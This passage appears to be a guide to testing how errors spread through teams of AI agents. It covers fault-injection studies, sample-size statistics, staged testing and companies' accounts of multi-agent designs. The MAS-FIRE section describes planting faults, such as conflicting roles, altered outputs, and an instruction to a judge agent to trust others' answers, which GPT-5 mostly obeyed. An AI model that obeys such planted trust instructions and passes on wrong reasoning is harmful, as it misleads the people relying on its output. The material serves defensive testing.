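Many communication faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to study by waiting for them in a live system, as *When Messages Go Wrong* points out. Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, planted 15 types of fault in three existing systems, using three methods:

- They changed the instructions, for example by giving one agent two conflicting roles.
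- They intercepted an agent's output and altered it, often using another model to make the error plausible.
- They left the text alone but repeated messages, looped them back to the sender or delivered them to the wrong agents.

Each system ran with GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. For two of the systems, the table shows the share of tasks they could normally solve that they still solved when a fault was present. MetaGPT writes code in a fixed sequence of steps. Table-Critic answers questions about tables, and a judge sends weak answers back for revision.

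| Fault | MetaGPT | Table-Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated, looped or misdirected messages | over 93% | not tested |
| A plan that can't be carried out | 44% to 56% | over 89% |
| Conflicting roles | 24% to 32% | 79% to 91% |
| An instruction to trust other agents | 0% | 6% with GPT-5, 71% with DeepSeek-V3 |

Extra messages did little harm because MetaGPT's software filters out duplicates and loops before the agents see them. Instructions to trust other agents did the most harm. In Table-Critic, Jia and colleagues told the judge to trust the answers it received, then put wrong reasoning into those answers. GPT-5 usually followed the instruction, while DeepSeek-V3 often challenged the reasoning anyway. A team that switches to a model that follows instructions more closely should therefore repeat its tests, even if the new model is better at the task.

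Jia and colleagues credit Table-Critic's review loop for much of its resilience. That is plausible, but the two systems also do different jobs, so comparing them can't isolate the loop's effect.

Each task ran only once per fault, so some of the scores are hard to interpret. The third system, Camel, completed only 38% of its shopping tasks with GPT-5 when nothing was wrong. If success were pure luck, a second run without a fault would succeed on only 38% of the tasks solved in the first. Camel kept 61% to 70% of its successes when an agent had conflicting roles, so its results weren't pure luck, but some of the lost tasks might have failed without the fault too. A team should therefore repeat some runs without a fault to see how much its results vary by chance.

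For the market report, the team could give the same wrong growth figure to one searcher, then to the writer, then to the checker. It should also put the figure in the shared brief to test for common-cause failure. In other runs, it should give one agent a correct figure while the others have a wrong one, to see how well corrections spread.

The team can estimate the adoption probability, β, and the correction rate, δ, from these runs. If the writer adopts a searcher's wrong figure in 18 of 60 exposures, the estimate of β is 30%, with a 95% interval of about 20% to 43%. The team should make separate estimates for each direction, because a writer may question a searcher's figures while the searchers accept whatever the writer sends.

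It should also record whether the final report was right. When Jia and colleagues planted faulty tool calls, the systems detected the problem in at least 85% of cases and always repaired the call when they did. But in the worst case, only about 61% of these tasks succeeded, so an error can still harm the result after the system repairs it.

If a language model counts the adoptions, people need to check a sample of its judgments. Reid and colleagues recommend repeating this check whenever the topology, task or model changes. Otherwise, a difference between two topologies could come from the judge. *Aegis* (2026) provides 9,533 runs labelled with the faulty agent and the type of error. These can help a team test a tool that traces errors to their source.

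### Change one link at a time

Six agents can have any combination of 15 two-way links, which makes 2^15 = 32,768 possible designs. A team can't test them all, but it can start from the star and try the 15 designs that differ from it by one link, five with a link removed and ten with a link added.

Adding a link usually adds messages, so the team should keep the total number of messages constant. With 30 messages per report, each of the star's ten directions can carry three, and each of the full mesh's 30 directions can carry one. The team should also limit message length, or agents may write longer messages. With a fixed total, a new link may not change early spread at all, as Niu and colleagues proved under simple assumptions. A team that plans to let traffic grow with the number of links should also test its pipeline without the fixed total.

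The team should give both designs the same briefs and the same planted errors, so that it can compare results pair by pair. Suppose adding a link between the papers agent and the patents agent makes nine wrong reports right and four right reports wrong, while the rest stay the same. A fair coin tossed 13 times gives a split at least that uneven about 27% of the time, so this result is not yet good evidence that the link helps.

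If the team tests all 15 changes and none has a real effect, there is about a 54% chance that at least one will appear significant at the usual 5% level (1 − 0.95^15, if the tests are independent), so the team should retest the winner on new briefs. Testing changes one at a time can also miss links that help only in combination, for example when an agent drops a wrong claim only after two others object.

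### Why rare cascades need so many runs

If a team plants 300 errors and sees no large cascade, it can say with 95% confidence that less than about 1% of such errors cause one, but not that the rate is zero. If the true rate were 1%, a test of this size would produce no large cascades about 5% of the time (0.99^300).

Comparing two designs takes far more runs. If large cascades have rates of p₁ and p₂, each design needs roughly

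7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs. The factor 7.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% chance of reporting one when there is none.

| Rates to tell apart | Runs needed per design |
|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | about 200 |
| 2% and 1% | about 2,300 |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | about 23,500 |

At the precision in the middle row, testing the star and its 15 one-link variations would take about 37,000 runs.

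These figures hold only if the runs are independent. If the 300 runs are 30 briefs repeated ten times each, and results for the same brief have a correlation of 0.2, they count as only 300 / (1 + 9 × 0.2) ≈ 107 independent runs. A team that saw no large cascade could then rule out only large-cascade rates above about 3%. For the same number of runs, a team therefore learns more from new briefs than from repeats.

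Planting errors makes the tests more efficient. If one ordinary report in ten contains an error of this kind, 300 planted errors give as much evidence about how errors spread as 3,000 ordinary reports. If 1% of planted errors caused a large cascade, the team would expect one large cascade per 1,000 ordinary reports. This conversion works only if the planted errors resemble the agents' own mistakes, and it leaves out failures in which no error spreads.

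The team also can't safely estimate how likely large cascades are from the number of medium ones. In Watts's threshold model, nearly all cascades can be tiny while a rare few spread through almost the whole network.

### What simulation can add

A team can measure acceptance rates with short queries and use them to simulate a million cascades. This takes little compute and helps the team decide which designs to test in full, but the simulation's estimate of the tail can be badly wrong even when its average is right.

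Suppose a searcher in the star has a wrong figure. The writer adopts it 10% of the time and sends it to the other four agents, each of which adopts it half the time. If they decide independently, the chance that all six agents end up wrong is 0.1 × 0.5⁴ ≈ 0.6%. If they share a model and always decide alike, the chance is 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%, eight times as high. The average cascade size is 1.3 agents in both cases. The team should therefore send the same message to all four and record their answers together, instead of measuring each agent separately and assuming independence.

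Small errors in measuring the acceptance rate also compound across agents. If the 50% rate comes from 60 queries, the true rate could plausibly be between 38% and 62%, so the chance that four independent agents all adopt the figure could range from 2% to 15%.

A method called splitting gets more information about the tail from live agents. The team saves each run's state once three agents have adopted the error, then restarts from those states many times. If 10% of runs reach three agents and 10% of the restarts go on to reach five, the rate of large cascades is about 1%. With 300 runs at each stage, this estimate can be about as precise as one from 1,650 ordinary runs. The gain is smaller if the saved states are few or very similar.

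### Test in stages

Reid and colleagues propose four stages of testing, each with more exposure to real consequences than the last. The market-report team could apply them like this:

1. In simulations and probes, it measures how single agents respond and runs small groups on simple cases.
2. In a sandbox, all six agents write reports on past markets where the right figures are known, without access to anything outside.
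3. In a pilot, the team produces a few real reports and people check every figure.
4. In full use, it monitors the failures it knows about and gives clients and staff a way to report new ones.

If a stage contradicts the one before it, Reid and colleagues advise finding out why before moving on. They also warn that close human supervision during a pilot can hide coordination problems that appear once people supervise less closely.

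To allow for differences between simulation and reality, they suggest multiplying the simulated failure rate by a safety factor. If the team has seen no failures, the result is zero, so the team can instead multiply the upper limit on the failure rate. For example, a limit of 1% and a factor of three give a planning figure of 3%. The team still has to use judgement to choose the factor.

To find rare failures, Reid and colleagues prefer stressing the pipeline deliberately to running it many times under normal conditions. They suggest cutting off communication, withholding information or adding a malfunctioning agent. These tests can show how a large cascade could happen, but not how often it will. They also recommend rewording prompts without changing the meaning, such as replacing "check the figures" with "verify the numbers". If that changes which of two wirings performs better, the team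 has learned little about wiring from the comparison.

### What builders of large teams changed

Companies that run large teams of agents have published accounts of what worked for them. They usually changed several things at once and had no control group, so these accounts describe experience rather than controlled experiments.

Anthropic's *How We Built Our Multi-Agent Research System* (2025) describes a lead agent that sends subagents to search in parallel. Anthropic reports that early versions started as many as 50 subagents, which distracted one another with too many updates. Subagents can now save their work to external storage instead of passing all of it through the lead agent. The lead has less to relay, but anything in the storage can reach every agent that reads it.

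Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, at first argued against such teams. *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), based on a session with co-founder Walden Yan, compares splitting a coding task to a game of telephone. For example, agents that separately build parts of a clone of the game Flappy Bird can make choices that don't fit together. *Context Engineering* (2025) quotes the company's two principles, that agents should share the full record of their work and that conflicting decisions hidden in their actions lead to bad results. Both principles support tight coupling, and a single agent is the extreme case.

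By April 2026, Cognition had found that a narrower kind of team works, in which several agents contribute ideas but only one at a time changes the code. According to ZenML, Cognition's review agent catches an average of two bugs per proposed change, 58% of them severe, though that average doesn't show how many bugs the agent misses.

Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes a system at Cursor that began with equal agents claiming tasks in a shared file. A lock let only one agent change the file at a time. Agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, so 20 agents got through only as much work as two or three. Removing the lock helped, but with no agent in charge, the agents avoided hard tasks.

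In the later design, planners divide up the work and can appoint planners below them. Each worker has its own copy of the code, doesn't communicate with other workers, and sends its planner a single handoff with its results, findings and concerns. Lin also removed an agent that checked and merged everyone's work, because hundreds of workers were waiting for it. Requiring every change to be free of errors also slowed the system, because many agents rushed to fix the same small fault. Cursor now accepts a small, steady rate of errors and suggests a final clean-up before release. At its peak, the system made about 1,000 code changes an hour.

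Lin concludes that "the right amount of structure is somewhere in the middle". Structure here means roles and rules rather than the number of links, and Cursor also changed models along the way, so this is weak evidence that an intermediate number of links works best. Cursor's tolerance for errors suits an experimental web browser that wasn't meant for outside use. It would suit a market report only if the final clean-up could reliably find wrong figures, which don't cause a program to crash.

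The largest team produced OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes groups of agents that could communicate within their own group. OpenAI gave the groups different versions of the problem and encouraged them to try varied approaches. Later it used Codex, its coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and put them into new prompts. The group that found the solution had about 10,000 agents and had received such prompts.

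The agents sent 2.7 million messages on this problem and wrote about 130 billion tokens, or roughly 48,000 per message. They therefore did a lot of work between messages, though OpenAI gives no breakdown of who wrote to whom. The finished proof also had a stronger check than most market reports get. A computer checked it in the formal language Lean, so a false step that spread among the agents could waste time but not remain in the final result.

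All four companies limit direct exchanges between at least some of their agents, and three describe an agent or tool that combines results. But the companies mostly publish the designs they kept, and their agents do different jobs. Adding agents or links also doesn't help when all the agents are waiting for the same thing. UT Austin makes this point in teaching slides about 16 Anthropic agents that built a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run.

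### Fewer links, more links or better checks

Removing a link makes sense when the receiving agent can do its job without it and the link carries more errors than corrections. In the market report, the links between searchers are the first to test, because each searcher covers different material. The case for removing them is stronger if a completely wrong report would be much worse than several small mistakes, or if the agents have no source to check one another's claims against.

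A new link is worth trying when a team finds in the log that one agent is guessing at information another agent has. If the industry agent and the news agent keep using different base years, a link between them may prevent more errors than it spreads. A link may also do so when an agent accepts a wrong figure because only another agent has the evidence against it. More links are also safer if a reliable test, like the one in Lean, can catch errors before they do damage.

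The links from the searchers to the writer have to stay, because the writer can't produce a report without them. If planted errors often get through these links, the team should check the figures against their sources before the writer sees them. The check must also be fast, or work will queue up behind it, as happened at Cursor. If the same errors appear when the agents work in isolation, the team should change the brief, the sources or the models instead.
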